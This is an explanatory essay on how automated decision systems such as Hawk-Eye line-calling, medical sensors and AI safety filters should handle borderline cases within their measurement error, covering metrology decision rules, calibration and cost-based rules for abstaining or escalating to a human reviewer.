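# How automated systems with the final say should handle cases within their own margin of error

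## Measurement error, thresholds and the final say

Some automated systems make decisions that take effect without anyone's approval. Examples include electronic line-calling in tennis, some diagnostic devices and the filters that block requests to AI models. These systems rely on measurements, which are never exact, so some cases fall too close to the threshold to classify reliably. Designers have to decide how a system should handle those cases, and people in sport, medicine and metrology (the science of measurement) have done so in quite different ways.

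In the fourth set of the 2007 Wimbledon men's final between Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, a shot by Nadal landed near the baseline and the umpire called it out. Nadal challenged the call, and Hawk-Eye, which reconstructs the ball's path from several camera feeds, put the ball in by 1 mm. *You cannot be serious!* (Collins and Evans, 2008) compares that margin with the 3.6 mm mean error that the system's maker gave on its website. Federer asked the umpire to turn the machine off. The umpire declined, and Nadal got a break point, which he converted for a 3–0 lead. Federer later told reporters that the umpire had seen the ball out too, according to Eurosport (2007). The maker later conceded that the ball was likely 1 mm in but that it could not prove this conclusively.

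The outer edge of the baseline is the threshold here, the value at which the decision changes. Hawk-Eye's 1 mm is the measured value, or the system's reading, and the true value is where the ball actually landed. Metrologists describe how far the true value may lie from the measured one with a standard uncertainty, which is a standard deviation. A mean error like the 3.6 mm is a related but different figure. Every threshold has a grey zone around it, the range of measured values in which the chance of a wrong decision is too high to ignore. Where the zone ends is a judgment, because somebody has to choose what chance of error to accept. Hawk-Eye also had final authority, the power to make a decision that takes effect without anyone else's approval.

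A wrong decision can be a false positive, which acts against a case that was on the permitted or healthy side of the threshold, or a false negative, which passes a case that was on the forbidden or diseased side. If Federer was right, the 2007 call was a false negative. (Metrologists often use the two labels the other way round, because for them a "positive" is an item that passes.)

### The odds at the limit

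The standard treatment of the problem is the metrology guide JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) also published as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). Its examples include voltmeters, drinks containers and waste water, but the mathematics applies to anything with one measurable property and a limit.

Take an upper limit T, a measured value y and a standard uncertainty u. If the possible true values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) around the reading, the probability that the true value is within the limit is

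Φ((T − y)/u)

The fraction is the number of standard uncertainties by which the reading is inside the limit. Φ converts this number, usually written z, into a probability, which is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. For a lower limit, the fraction becomes (y − T)/u. In one of OIML's examples, a metal drinks container must withstand at least 490 kPa. A destructive test gives a bursting strength of 509.7 kPa with a standard uncertainty of 8.6 kPa, so z is 19.7/8.6, or about 2.3, and the probability that the container met the requirement is 99%.

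| Room between reading and limit (z) | Chance that the true value is on the same side as the reading | Chance that it is on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.84 | 80% | 20% |
| 1.28 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.64 | 95% | 5% |
| 2.33 | 99% | 1% |
| 3.09 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

When the reading y equals the limit T, the fraction is zero and Φ(0) is one half, so whichever way the system decides, it will be wrong about half the time. A better instrument, with a smaller u, does not change these odds, but it narrows the band of readings around the limit where the odds are nearly as bad.

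The formula assumes that almost all the available information comes from the measurement. When a lot is known beforehand, for example that a factory's parts hardly ever come out near the limit, that knowledge changes the odds, and OIML's guide uses Bayes' theorem to combine it with the measurement. Such a factory will also have few doubtful cases.

### Three decision rules

Given those odds, where should the system start to act? OIML describes three common rules.

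Simple acceptance takes the reading at face value, so an item passes if its measured value is within the limit and fails otherwise. It is also called "shared risk", since the producer and the user of the measurement both agree to accept the errors. The rule usually comes with a condition on the instrument. In one version from legal metrology, a measuring instrument passes if its measured error is within the permitted maximum and if twice the standard uncertainty of that measurement is no more than a third of the maximum. The condition is important. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the body that accredits British laboratories, calls a decision "worthless" if nobody considered uncertainty at any stage, because the risk of error could then be any size. Hawk-Eye's 2007 call was simple acceptance, with the International Tennis Federation's accuracy test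 as the condition.

Under guarded acceptance, the system passes an item only if the reading is inside the limit by a set margin, called a guard band. A common width is two standard uncertainties, which keeps the chance that a passed item is over the limit to 2.3% at most. Guarded acceptance suits cases where a false negative would be the worse mistake. In a UKAS example, a product that must stay at or below 4 °C passes only if its measured temperature is below 4 °C by at least the width of the guard band.

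Guarded rejection puts the guard band on the far side of the limit, so that the system acts against a case only on clear evidence. OIML's example is speed enforcement. The limit is 100 km/h, and a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of whatever speed v it reads. The police want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit before they issue a ticket. From the table, 99.9% requires 3.09 standard uncertainties of room, so v has to exceed 100 by 3.09 × 0.02v. Solving for v gives

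v = 100 / (1 − 3.09 × 0.02) ≈ 107 km/h

and the police write no tickets for readings below that.

By the same formula, a reading of 104 km/h already makes it about 97% likely that the driver was speeding, but the guard band lets that driver go. Chance also still decides some cases, since drivers whose true speed is 107 km/h now get a ticket about half the time. The errors there let speeding drivers escape, and innocent drivers are hardly ever penalized. With a given instrument, a guard band can only lower one kind of error by raising the other. OIML counts the choice of how to trade them among the "business or policy decisions" that lie outside metrology.

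### Noise, vague rules and unreadable inputs

All of this assumes, as OIML states at the outset, that the property is defined well enough to have an essentially unique true value. Often it isn't, and then a case can be doubtful for reasons unrelated to u.

The formula describes uncertainty from measurement noise. The ball landed in a definite place, and more or faster cameras would locate it more accurately.

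A vague rule is a different problem. Collins and Evans argue that the edge of a line painted on grass cannot be defined to within a millimetre, because grass and paint don't form an edge that sharp and the machine that paints the line wobbles. Tennis balls are furry, so their edges are unclear too. "In by 1 mm" therefore describes a ball and a line inside Hawk-Eye's virtual court, and may not describe anything on the real one. JCGM, the joint committee behind JCGM 106, uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the thing measured. This uncertainty sets a practical minimum for any measurement of that thing, even with a better camera.

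Philosophers make the same distinction between relative and absolute borderline cases. A case is borderline relative to a method when that method cannot settle it but another might, as when people cannot tell by looking whether a boy is obese and his mother works out his body mass index instead. It is absolutely borderline when no method of inquiry would settle it. The means of answering the question are incomplete in the first case, while the second involves what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls "incompleteness in the question itself". The entry also warns against declaring a question unanswerable too quickly. For example, one can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds like a riddle.

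For AI filters, the vague rule is probably the bigger difficulty. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the word "harmful" as an example. The word is ambiguous because the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational. Even when one of those meanings is specified, the word is still vague, because it is often indeterminate whether a particular text is, say, emotionally harmful. A large language model (LLM) that has to label the text will still give a definite answer, which hides the fact that the case is borderline.

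*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a language model takes over from people in rating texts for properties like toxicity. It divides the disagreement among human raters into lapses of attention, real differences in how people read the task, and an effect of the form itself, which makes raters choose yes or no even when both seem reasonable. Only the lapses behave like measurement noise. In a test with five commercial models, the usual way of checking models against human labels selected one that performed 34% worse than the model selected by a method that allowed for more than one right answer.

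A more detailed rule helps when the existing one is vague, and cricket has an example. Two small sticks, the bails, rest on top of the wicket, and the ball counts as having hit the wicket only if a bail falls. Sometimes a ball brushes the wicket and no bail falls, but nobody calls the bails inaccurate, because their fall defines a hit. Collins and Evans point out that tennis could treat Hawk-Eye the same way, so that "in" would mean "in according to Hawk-Eye" and players would complain of bad luck instead of error. That would remove the basis for the 2007 dispute, but tennis had not adopted this definition when they wrote. The tennis federation was testing line-calling systems against high-speed cameras, which would make little sense if the system's output were correct by definition. Such a definition also changes the question slightly, and whoever adopts it should say so and defend the new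 line on grounds such as simplicity and closeness to the old usage.

Automated systems also receive inputs they cannot read at all. Hawk-Eye's director said in 2003 that in cricket the system needed one to two feet of travel after the bounce to track the ball, and that the company offered broadcasters no replay when the ball had travelled less. That is sensible, because in those cases there is no reading to be more or less precise about. Many classifiers have no such safeguard. A text filter given a message in a language that was barely present in its training data will usually still return a score that looks like any other. Extra precision does not help with these cases or with the vague ones. For unreadable inputs, the system needs a way to detect that it cannot read them, and another way to decide the case.

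### What final authority changes

Collins and Evans distinguish a decision aid from a decision-maker. When a machine only advises, a person can notice that a reading looks wrong and discount it. People also apply unwritten rules to close calls, without needing to be programmed to do so. In cricket, for example, an umpire may have to judge whether a ball that struck the batsman's leg would otherwise have hit the wicket. Umpires rarely give a batsman out if he was standing well forward, because the projected path is then long and uncertain.

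When an automated system has the final say, no one can overrule it. A few months before the Wimbledon final, Nadal lost a challenge in Dubai to Mikhail Youzhny. According to the newspaper report that Collins and Evans quote, Nadal, the umpire and even Youzhny thought the ball had landed out, and Nadal said that the mark on the court showed it. Hawk-Eye's ruling stood because officials had to accept it. Hawk-Eye may still have been right (its maker argues that a fast ball can skid and fool the eye), but if it was wrong, nobody on the court could correct it.

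So designers have to build the treatment of close cases into the system before the first one arrives. OIML expects a decision rule to be documented and, in practice, "previously established and stated". If designers write no such rule, the system defaults to simple acceptance, without the condition on uncertainty that justifies it. More is missing when a language model interprets an unclear term. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that courts and medical bodies usually record their reasons for settling such a term and provide a way to appeal, while a model's reading typically comes with neither.

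Giving a system the final say can also change the decisions of the people who work beside it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) compared tennis umpires' calls before and after Hawk-Eye review. Once review was active, the adjusted share of balls that umpires called in rose from 42.8% to 49.0%. They made fewer mistakes on balls that had landed in and more on balls that had landed out. Designers may therefore misjudge how many close cases will reach a system if they base their estimate on how people behaved before it existed.

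For close line calls, Collins and Evans suggested several rules: always in, always out, a replayed point, the umpire's judgment, or an openly random draw, which they thought was more or less what happened already. Across sport, medicine and AI the main options are these:

- let the reading stand;
- favour one side, with a guard band or some other benefit of the doubt;
- keep an earlier decision, such as an official's call, unless the reading clearly contradicts it;
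- abstain, by giving no verdict or a third one such as "indeterminate", or retest (in one UKAS example a pressure up to 120 kPa passes, one above 130 kPa fails, and anything in between means "Retest");
- escalate, which means passing the case to a person, who then decides it;
- state the uncertainty along with the decision.

Methods for handling borderline cases differ in their drawbacks and in who bears them, and a designer can combine methods. For example, OIML describes a screening test for nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter in farm animals that also occurs naturally in some of them. The threshold is 2.00 µg per litre, but the laboratory treats a sample as suspect only if it measures at least 2.37, which favours the farmer. A suspect sample then goes to a confirmatory test.

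## Measuring how wide the grey zone is

Before choosing among these responses, a designer needs to know which cases are close enough to be doubtful. The formula for the odds takes a standard uncertainty, but manufacturers tend to publish other figures, such as an average error or an undefined "margin". The designer first has to find out what the published figure describes and convert it to a standard uncertainty. The designer then picks an acceptable chance of a wrong decision and multiplies the standard uncertainty by the matching z to get the width of the grey zone on each side of the threshold.

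### The 2007 Wimbledon call

Collins and Evans did the first part of this for Hawk-Eye, starting from its mean error of 3.6 mm, which This Is Hampshire, a local news site, traces to tests by the International Tennis Federation (ITF) in 2006. If the errors follow a normal distribution and aren't biased in one direction, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean error, or 4.5 mm. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within two standard deviations of the centre, so 1 reading in 20 would be off by more than about 9 mm. One in 100 would be off by more than 11.7 mm.

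An error of 9 mm doesn't change the call if the ball lands 30 mm from the edge, or if the error moves the reading further onto the correct side. The chance that a given reading is on the wrong side is more useful for a rule about close calls. With a standard uncertainty of 4.5 mm, that chance falls to 5% at 1.64 × 4.5 = 7.4 mm from the edge, and to 1% at 10.5 mm. A designer who accepts a 5% chance of error has a grey zone about 15 mm wide, counting both sides of the edge. Nadal's ball, at 1 mm, was well inside it. The fraction in the formula is 1/4.5, or 0.22, so the ball was 59% likely to be in and 41% likely to be out.

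Players challenge many balls in this zone. George Mather, who studied 1,380 challenges, told Collins and Evans that Hawk-Eye had measured roughly 13% of them within 5 mm of the line and 25% within 10 mm. If the readings were spread evenly within those bands, a system with normally distributed errors of this size would get about 1 challenge in 20 wrong. HeraldNet's *Accuracy of line-calling system questioned* reported that Paul Hawkins, Hawk-Eye's inventor and managing director, put its accuracy at around 99.9%. Both figures could be right if Hawkins was counting every ball, since most balls land far from any line.

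Collins and Evans called their numbers "as if" calculations. They did not know the distribution of the errors, or whether physical limits ruled out very large ones. They also didn't know whether 3.6 mm was an average over both slow lobs and fast drives. If it was, the error on a fast ball could be larger, especially along its direction of travel. A serve can reach 150 mph. At 120 frames per second, the rate a cricket website had reported for Hawk-Eye's cameras, a ball at that speed moves about 56 cm between frames, and software has to estimate its path in between.

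Hawk-Eye rejected the calculation. According to Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis's Ball-Caller?*, its inventors replied that the errors don't follow a normal distribution, but they didn't publish the actual distribution. The Cardiff researchers answered that they couldn't use a different one without more information. Hawkins also said that the system had made the right call in every one of more than 1,000 tests. In *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (Lippe and Kerschbaumer, 2008), he added that the reference measurement is imperfect too. Picking out the moment of first contact on high-speed video is slightly subjective, so no system could score 0 mm. Some of the 3.6 mm may therefore be error in the reference measurement, not in Hawk-Eye.

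The objection about the distribution has some merit. The ITF required every error to be 10 mm or less. Normal errors with a standard deviation of 4.5 mm would exceed that limit on about 2.6% of shots, so a system with such errors would pass a 100-shot test only about 7% of the time. Hawk-Eye passed the ITF's test, so its large errors were probably rarer than Collins and Evans assumed, at least under test conditions.

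This hardly changes the odds on the 2007 call, though. If Hawk-Eye were never off by more than 7.2 mm, and every error up to that size were equally likely, the mean error would still be 3.6 mm, and a ball measured 1 mm in would have been out 43% of the time. The shape of the distribution matters more for readings further from the line, where it determines how quickly the chance of a wrong call falls with distance.

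### What a "margin" means

More recent figures for Hawk-Eye are smaller but less clear. The law firm Burges Salmon, writing about Wimbledon in 2025, repeats a reported "accuracy margin" of 2.2 mm. If that is a mean error, as the earlier 3.6 mm figure was, the chance of a wrong call falls to 5% at 4.5 mm from the edge. If it instead means that 95% of errors are within 2.2 mm, the chance falls to 5% at 1.8 mm.

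Baseball has the same problem. A pitch that the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if any part of the ball touches an imaginary zone above home plate, and since 2026 players in the top American league have been able to challenge the umpire's call and have a camera system settle it. The league, in MLB (2026), gives the system's "margin of error" as around one-sixth of an inch, or 4.2 mm, without defining the term. Take a pitch that the system measures as 0.1 inch outside the zone. The chance that it was really a strike depends heavily on the definition (normal errors again):

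| What "one-sixth of an inch" could mean | Standard uncertainty | Chance that the pitch was a strike | Distance from the edge at which the chance of error falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error (half of all errors are smaller) | 0.25 in | 34% | 0.41 in |
| Mean error | 0.21 in | 32% | 0.34 in |
| Standard deviation | 0.17 in | 27% | 0.27 in |
| 95% bound | 0.09 in | 12% | 0.14 in |

The first reading of the term is probably the right one. Sports Illustrated puts the system's median error at less than one-fifth of an inch, and the league reported a median of about 0.16 inch for spring training in 2026. The league had earlier acknowledged a margin for error but had not told players how large it was, according to a report in The Athletic cited by NBC Sports (2025).

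League officials later told The Athletic that they were 95% confident of a reported position to within 0.39 inch, and 99% confident to within 0.48 inch. If errors were normally distributed with a median of 0.16 inch, those bounds would be wider, at about 0.46 and 0.61 inch. Large errors may be rarer than the normal curve implies, as they probably were in Hawk-Eye's tennis tests. Or the league may be measuring the straight-line distance between the true and reported positions, which combines sideways and vertical error. In that case the uncertainty at any one edge of the zone is smaller, around 0.15 inch, and the pitch in the example was a strike about a quarter of the time. A designer needs two or three such figures, rather than a single "margin", to check whether errors are normally distributed.

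### What the tennis tests tolerate

A certificate from a testing body is another common source of accuracy figures. The ITF's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (January 2026 edition), its test procedures, sorts systems into Gold, Silver and Bronze. Testers use a cannon to fire at least ten balls at each of five or more places near the court's lines. They film each bounce with calibrated high-speed cameras and compare the system's measurement with theirs.

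A Gold system has to correctly call every ball that lands within 100 mm of the line's outside edge, "with a tolerance of ± 5 mm". Collins and Evans found an earlier version of this rule baffling, because a system that is 5 mm off can hardly be 100% correct, and asked the ITF to explain it. The ITF replied that a wrong call is acceptable if the ball landed within 5 mm of the edge and the measurement is off by no more than 10 mm. For example, a ball that lands 4 mm out may be measured as 2 mm in, but not as 8 mm in. The average error on any one line may be up to 5 mm, and no single error may exceed 10 mm. These three limits are the same as in 2008.

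So a Gold certificate contains almost no information about how often a system is right on a ball like Nadal's. The perfect record that Hawkins cited is also hard to interpret, because a wrong call that close to the line would not have counted as a failure. The tests also produced little evidence from that zone. The ITF told Collins and Evans that a full evaluation used 80 to 120 bounces, about 10% of them within 5 mm of the edge.

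The ITF's limits for live match data have a similar gap. A Gold system that makes calls in real time may miss a bounce or call one incorrectly no more than once in 12 hours of play. But auditors record an incorrect call only if it was "clearly wrong", so this error rate leaves out most of the grey zone.

Silver systems need to get 80% of calls right within 25 mm of the edge, and 95% between 25 and 100 mm. If the test balls land evenly across the inner band and the errors are normally distributed, a system that just reaches 80% has a standard uncertainty of about 13 mm, and its chance of a wrong call falls to 5% only at 21 mm from the edge. On baselines and service lines, a Bronze system needs only 65% in the inner band, where a coin toss would get 50%. That corresponds to a standard uncertainty of about 31 mm and a grey zone that extends about 5 cm on each side of the edge.

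Officials can also recheck a Gold system at a tournament, usually before play starts, with ten shots at each of three places. They combine the results in an Accuracy Score, which has to stay below 10:

Accuracy Score = 10 × (A + B + C) / √n

A is the average error in millimetres, B is the number of errors above 10 mm, C is the number of wrong calls outside the 5 mm tolerance, and n is the number of shots. A system with an average error of 3 mm over 30 shots, one error above 10 mm and one wrong call outside the tolerance scores 10 × (3 + 1 + 1)/√30, or 9.1, and passes. In the original evaluation, either the large error or the wrong call would have broken a requirement.

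The formula can also let a system pass after more shots even if its accuracy hasn't improved. If a system scores 10 or more, officials take 10 to 15 further shots at a fourth place and recalculate. A system with an average error of 6 mm and no other faults scores 11.0 after 30 shots. If it performs exactly the same on ten more, its score drops to 9.5 and it passes, even though 6 mm is above the 5 mm limit for Gold. The score drops because dividing by √n lowers the contribution of the average as shots accumulate. The score may work as a quick check for a camera that has moved, but a designer shouldn't treat a pass as a measurement of the grey zone.

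### When the error depends on the case

All these calculations use one standard uncertainty for every case, but in practice it varies. In 2006 Hawkins put Hawk-Eye's accuracy in predicting a cricket ball's path at 5 mm in most cases, but at 20 mm when the ball hit the batsman soon after bouncing, because the cameras then recorded less of its path. A grey zone based on the 5 mm figure would be a quarter of the width needed for those balls. The ITF deals with some of this variation by testing systems separately on hard, grass and clay courts, and by requiring outdoor tests before it approves a system for outdoor use.

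The variation is more serious when it follows differences between people. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that carries oxygen. Melanin in the skin absorbs some of the light, which can make the device read too high. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings from hospital patients with blood samples taken at nearly the same time. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, which seems reassuring, the blood sample showed a saturation below 88% in 11.7% of comparisons for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In a second group of hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The study used recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin pigmentation.

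A single accuracy figure can hide a difference in bias between groups of patients. For common finger sensors, 2013 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a root-mean-square error of no more than 3 percentage points. Manufacturers calculate this figure by squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root, which combines bias (a consistent lean in one direction) with random scatter. Suppose a device reads 2 points too high on average in one group, with a standard deviation of 2 points around that average. Its root-mean-square error in that group is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, which is within the recommended limit. When it shows 91% for a patient in that group, the chance that the true saturation is below 88% is 31%. For a patient whose readings have the same scatter but no bias, the chance is 7%.

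Bias moves the grey zone, so widening it around the old threshold is a poor remedy. The designer has to measure the bias in each group and correct for it, or find a sensor that doesn't have it. The FDA's 2013 guidance makes that hard, because it accepts studies with as few as ten people, only two of whom need to have dark skin. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that recommends at least 150 participants and a direct assessment of skin tone, but the 2013 recommendations stand until the agency issues a final version.

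### Classifiers without a true value

A filter that screens requests to an AI model scores how likely a text is to be harmful, say from 0 to 1. Its designers have to use labels from people as the reference, because no physical measurement can establish the correct score the way a blood test can establish what an oximeter should have read.

Operators of a text filter can measure its grey zone with a large sample of labelled texts. They group the texts by score and work out what share of each group the labellers called harmful. Plotting these shares against the scores gives a calibration curve. If the filter is well calibrated, about 70% of the texts with scores near 0.7 are harmful, and the same holds for other scores. The grey zone consists of the scores where the curve shows too high a chance of a wrong decision. For instance, if only 75% of the texts scored around 0.95 are harmful, a filter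 that blocks them is wrong one time in four, rather than the one in 20 implied by the score.

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the expected calibration error. They group the decisions by the model's confidence in them, and in each group take the gap between the average confidence and the share of decisions that were correct:

Expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

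Here nₖ is the number of decisions in group k and N is the total, so large groups count for more. This weighting can hide poor calibration in close cases. Suppose a filter assigns 99% confidence to 950 of 1,000 decisions and is right about 99% of the time. It assigns 90% confidence to the other 50 but is right only 60% of the time. The expected calibration error is only 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, even though the filter is badly overconfident in the cases that need a special rule.

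*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined nine guard models, which are language models that classify requests and responses as safe or unsafe. Across 12 benchmarks, the models tended to be overconfident. Their calibration was markedly poor on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a model's safeguards, and varied with the model that wrote the response. A grey zone measured on ordinary requests is therefore likely to be too narrow for jailbreaks.

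The researchers also tried corrections that need no retraining. One of them, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw outputs by a constant fitted on labelled examples. A constant above 1 makes all the probabilities less extreme. Temperature scaling improved calibration, which gives the designer a more accurate estimate of the filter's uncertainty. But it doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because it keeps the texts in the same order and so can't help the filter tell a harmful text from a harmless one with the same score.

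Calibration also depends on the mix of texts. Suppose designers calibrate a filter on a test set in which half the texts are harmful, and a score of 0.9 correctly means a 90% chance of harm. They then deploy it where 1% of requests are harmful. If harmful and harmless texts each keep the same distribution of scores, a request that scores 0.9 now has only about an 8% chance of being harmful, because the odds of harm fall from 9:1 to 9:99. Designers therefore have to build the calibration curve from traffic similar to what the filter will handle.

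Disagreement among labellers sets a further limit. When three out of five people call a text harmful, developers commonly record "harmful" and discard the split. A model that scores this text 0.99 then looks better calibrated than one that scores it 0.6, though 0.6 better describes what people think. Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual comparison with human labels led to the choice of an inferior model, which shows that the choice of reference can matter a lot. Developers can instead have several people label each text near the threshold and keep the proportions. If the labellers still split 60 to 40 after reading the policy carefully, even the best possible filter will disagree with two in five of them on that text, and only a clearer policy can narrow that part of the grey zone.

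## Comparing the costs of deciding, abstaining and asking a person

With a calibration curve, a filter's operators can estimate how likely a particular request is to be harmful. What they should do with the request also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake and the cost of asking a person. The method for weighing these costs comes from C. K. Chow's work on machines that read printed characters. Worn or smudged type makes some characters hard to identify, and a machine can "reject" such a character, or give no answer. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) assigned costs to the consequences of each decision and derived the system with the lowest expected cost.

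The rule is simplest when all errors cost the same. Hellman and Raviv (1970) explain in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that the machine rejects a case when the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold set by the relative costs of error and rejection. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, the machine should reject any case where that probability is below 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so the machine only has to determine whether the probability is above or below 80%, not its exact value.

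### The rule with unequal costs

For most filters and medical tests, the two errors have different costs. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, M the cost of a false negative (a missed harm), B the cost of a false positive (a wrongful block) and R the cost of a review. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are:

- pass: pM
- block: (1 − p)B
- escalate: R

Without a reviewer, the system should block when (1 − p)B is less than pM, which means when p is above B/(M + B). With a reviewer, escalation is cheaper than passing when R < pM, and cheaper than blocking when R < (1 − p)B. Solving both for p gives the range in which to escalate:

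R/M < p < 1 − R/B

This range exists only if R/M is smaller than 1 − R/B, which rearranges to

R < MB/(M + B)

The right-hand side is the expected cost of deciding at the point where passing and blocking are equally expensive. If a review costs more than that, deciding without one always has a lower expected cost. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, derives the same thresholds from a more general formula and credits the condition on R to earlier work by Pietraszek.

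Suppose that a missed harm costs 100, a wrongful block 5 and a review 1, and let p be the probability that a case is harmful. Without review, the system should block when p is above 5/105, or about 0.048. This threshold is far below one half because a missed harm costs 20 times as much as a wrongful block. If a reviewer who is always right is available, the system should escalate when p is between 0.01 (1/100) and 0.80 (1 − 1/5). Review would be worthwhile for some cases as long as it cost less than 500/105, or about 4.76.

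Real reviewers make mistakes. If this one misjudges 20% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, escalation costs the review plus the expected cost of those mistakes:

1 + 0.2 × 100p + 0.2 × 5(1 − p) = 2 + 19p

Passing costs 100p, so escalation costs less than passing when 2 + 19p < 100p, or p > 2/81 ≈ 0.025. Blocking costs 5 − 5p, so escalation costs less than blocking when 2 + 19p < 5 − 5p, or p < 3/24 = 0.125. The range of p where escalation costs least has shrunk from 0.01–0.80 to 0.025–0.125, almost entirely at the upper end.

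| Chance of harm (p) | Pass | Block | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1 | 2.10 |
| 0.05 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 1 | 2.95 |
| 0.20 | 20.00 | 4.00 | 1 | 5.80 |
| 0.50 | 50.00 | 2.50 | 1 | 11.50 |
| 0.90 | 90.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 19.10 |

At p = 0.50, the system should block the request without asking the reviewer, even though an even chance may seem like the best time to ask. If the fallible reviewer called the request harmless, Bayes' theorem would still give a 20% chance that it was harmful, and the system should block anything above 4.8%. Asking is worthwhile only where the reviewer's answer could change the decision and the benefit of that change exceeds the cost of asking. With these costs, a reviewer who errs more than about 39% of the time isn't worth asking about any request.

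Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to order a test. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, describe two thresholds devised by Pauker and Kassirer. Below the lower one, tuberculosis would be too unlikely to treat even after a positive result, and above the upper one, it would be too likely to go untreated even after a negative result. The basic formula leaves out the cost of the test, so a designer who borrows it has to add R.

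These comparisons depend on p being accurate. In the earlier example of a filter calibrated on the wrong mix of texts, a score of 0.9 meant an actual 8% chance of harm. An operator who trusts the score blocks the request at an expected cost of 4.6, when sending it to a perfect reviewer would have cost 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case.

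### How many cases to decide

Machine-learning researchers study abstention under the name selective classification. A selective classifier answers when its confidence score reaches a cut-off and abstains otherwise. Raising the cut-off usually lowers the error rate among the decided cases, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases decided. According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener set out this trade-off in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep neural networks in 2017.

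A designer who can't assign a cost to abstention can still choose a point on the curve of error rate against abstention rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes models that limit the error rate or the share of undecided cases, as alternatives to Chow's costs. Either way, each further abstention prevents fewer errors. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts, Chow showed in 1970 that the steepness of the curve equals the rejection threshold. If the cases at the cut-off have a 20% chance of error, abstaining on five more of them avoids about one mistake, but if the chance is 2%, avoiding one mistake takes about fifty more abstentions.

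How good the trade-off can get depends on how well the confidence score ranks cases by how likely the model is to be right. A model that is right on 90% of cases could in principle decide 90% of them without error, if it ranked all its mistakes last. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far real models fall short of this. Some of the shortfall comes from inherently ambiguous cases, and some from weak models or poor ranking. In their image tests, averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, while temperature scaling, which barely changes the ranking, hardly reduced it. A system that ranks cases poorly will send reviewers many of the wrong ones, even if its scores are well calibrated.

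The confidence score is also least reliable when it is most needed, on degraded or unfamiliar inputs. When Rabanser and Papernot tested models on corrupted images, and on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data, the shortfall grew and the models became "over-confidently wrong". *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar problem with missing evidence. When Google's Gemini model answered questions about videos with only a third of the usual frames, its confidence changed only modestly. A rule that escalates low-confidence answers would have missed much of this loss of evidence.

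Designers can add a separate check for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call this novelty rejection and distinguish it from ambiguity rejection, which covers cases where the classes overlap or the model is too simple. A novelty check can run before the classifier and compare each input with the training data, so it doesn't rely on the classifier's confidence. It suits the unreadable inputs discussed earlier, such as a message in an unfamiliar language. Some abstention seems unavoidable here, because *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that no guarantee can hold under arbitrary changes in the inputs unless the designer assumes something about their structure or lets the system abstain.

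### Training the model around the reviewer

Selective classification looks only at the model's confidence, so it may hand over cases that the reviewer finds just as hard. Learning to defer addresses this by training on the reviewer's past answers as well. The system learns an answer for each case and also learns when to hand the case over. In the standard version, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out before extending it, the best policy is to defer when

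P(reviewer is right on this case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right on this case)

When several reviewers are available, the system can also choose among them. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulated three experts who each knew different categories of image, and its method learned to send images to the more suitable experts.

The standard rule counts all errors equally and treats deferral as free, which can be badly wrong for a safety filter. With the costs used above and the reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the rule defers at p = 0.50 because the model's best answer is right only half the time. Deferring costs 11.5, while blocking would cost 2.5. At p = 0.05, the rule passes the case because the answer "harmless" is right 95% of the time. Passing costs 5, while escalating would cost 2.95. Designers need to include M, B and R in the training objective.

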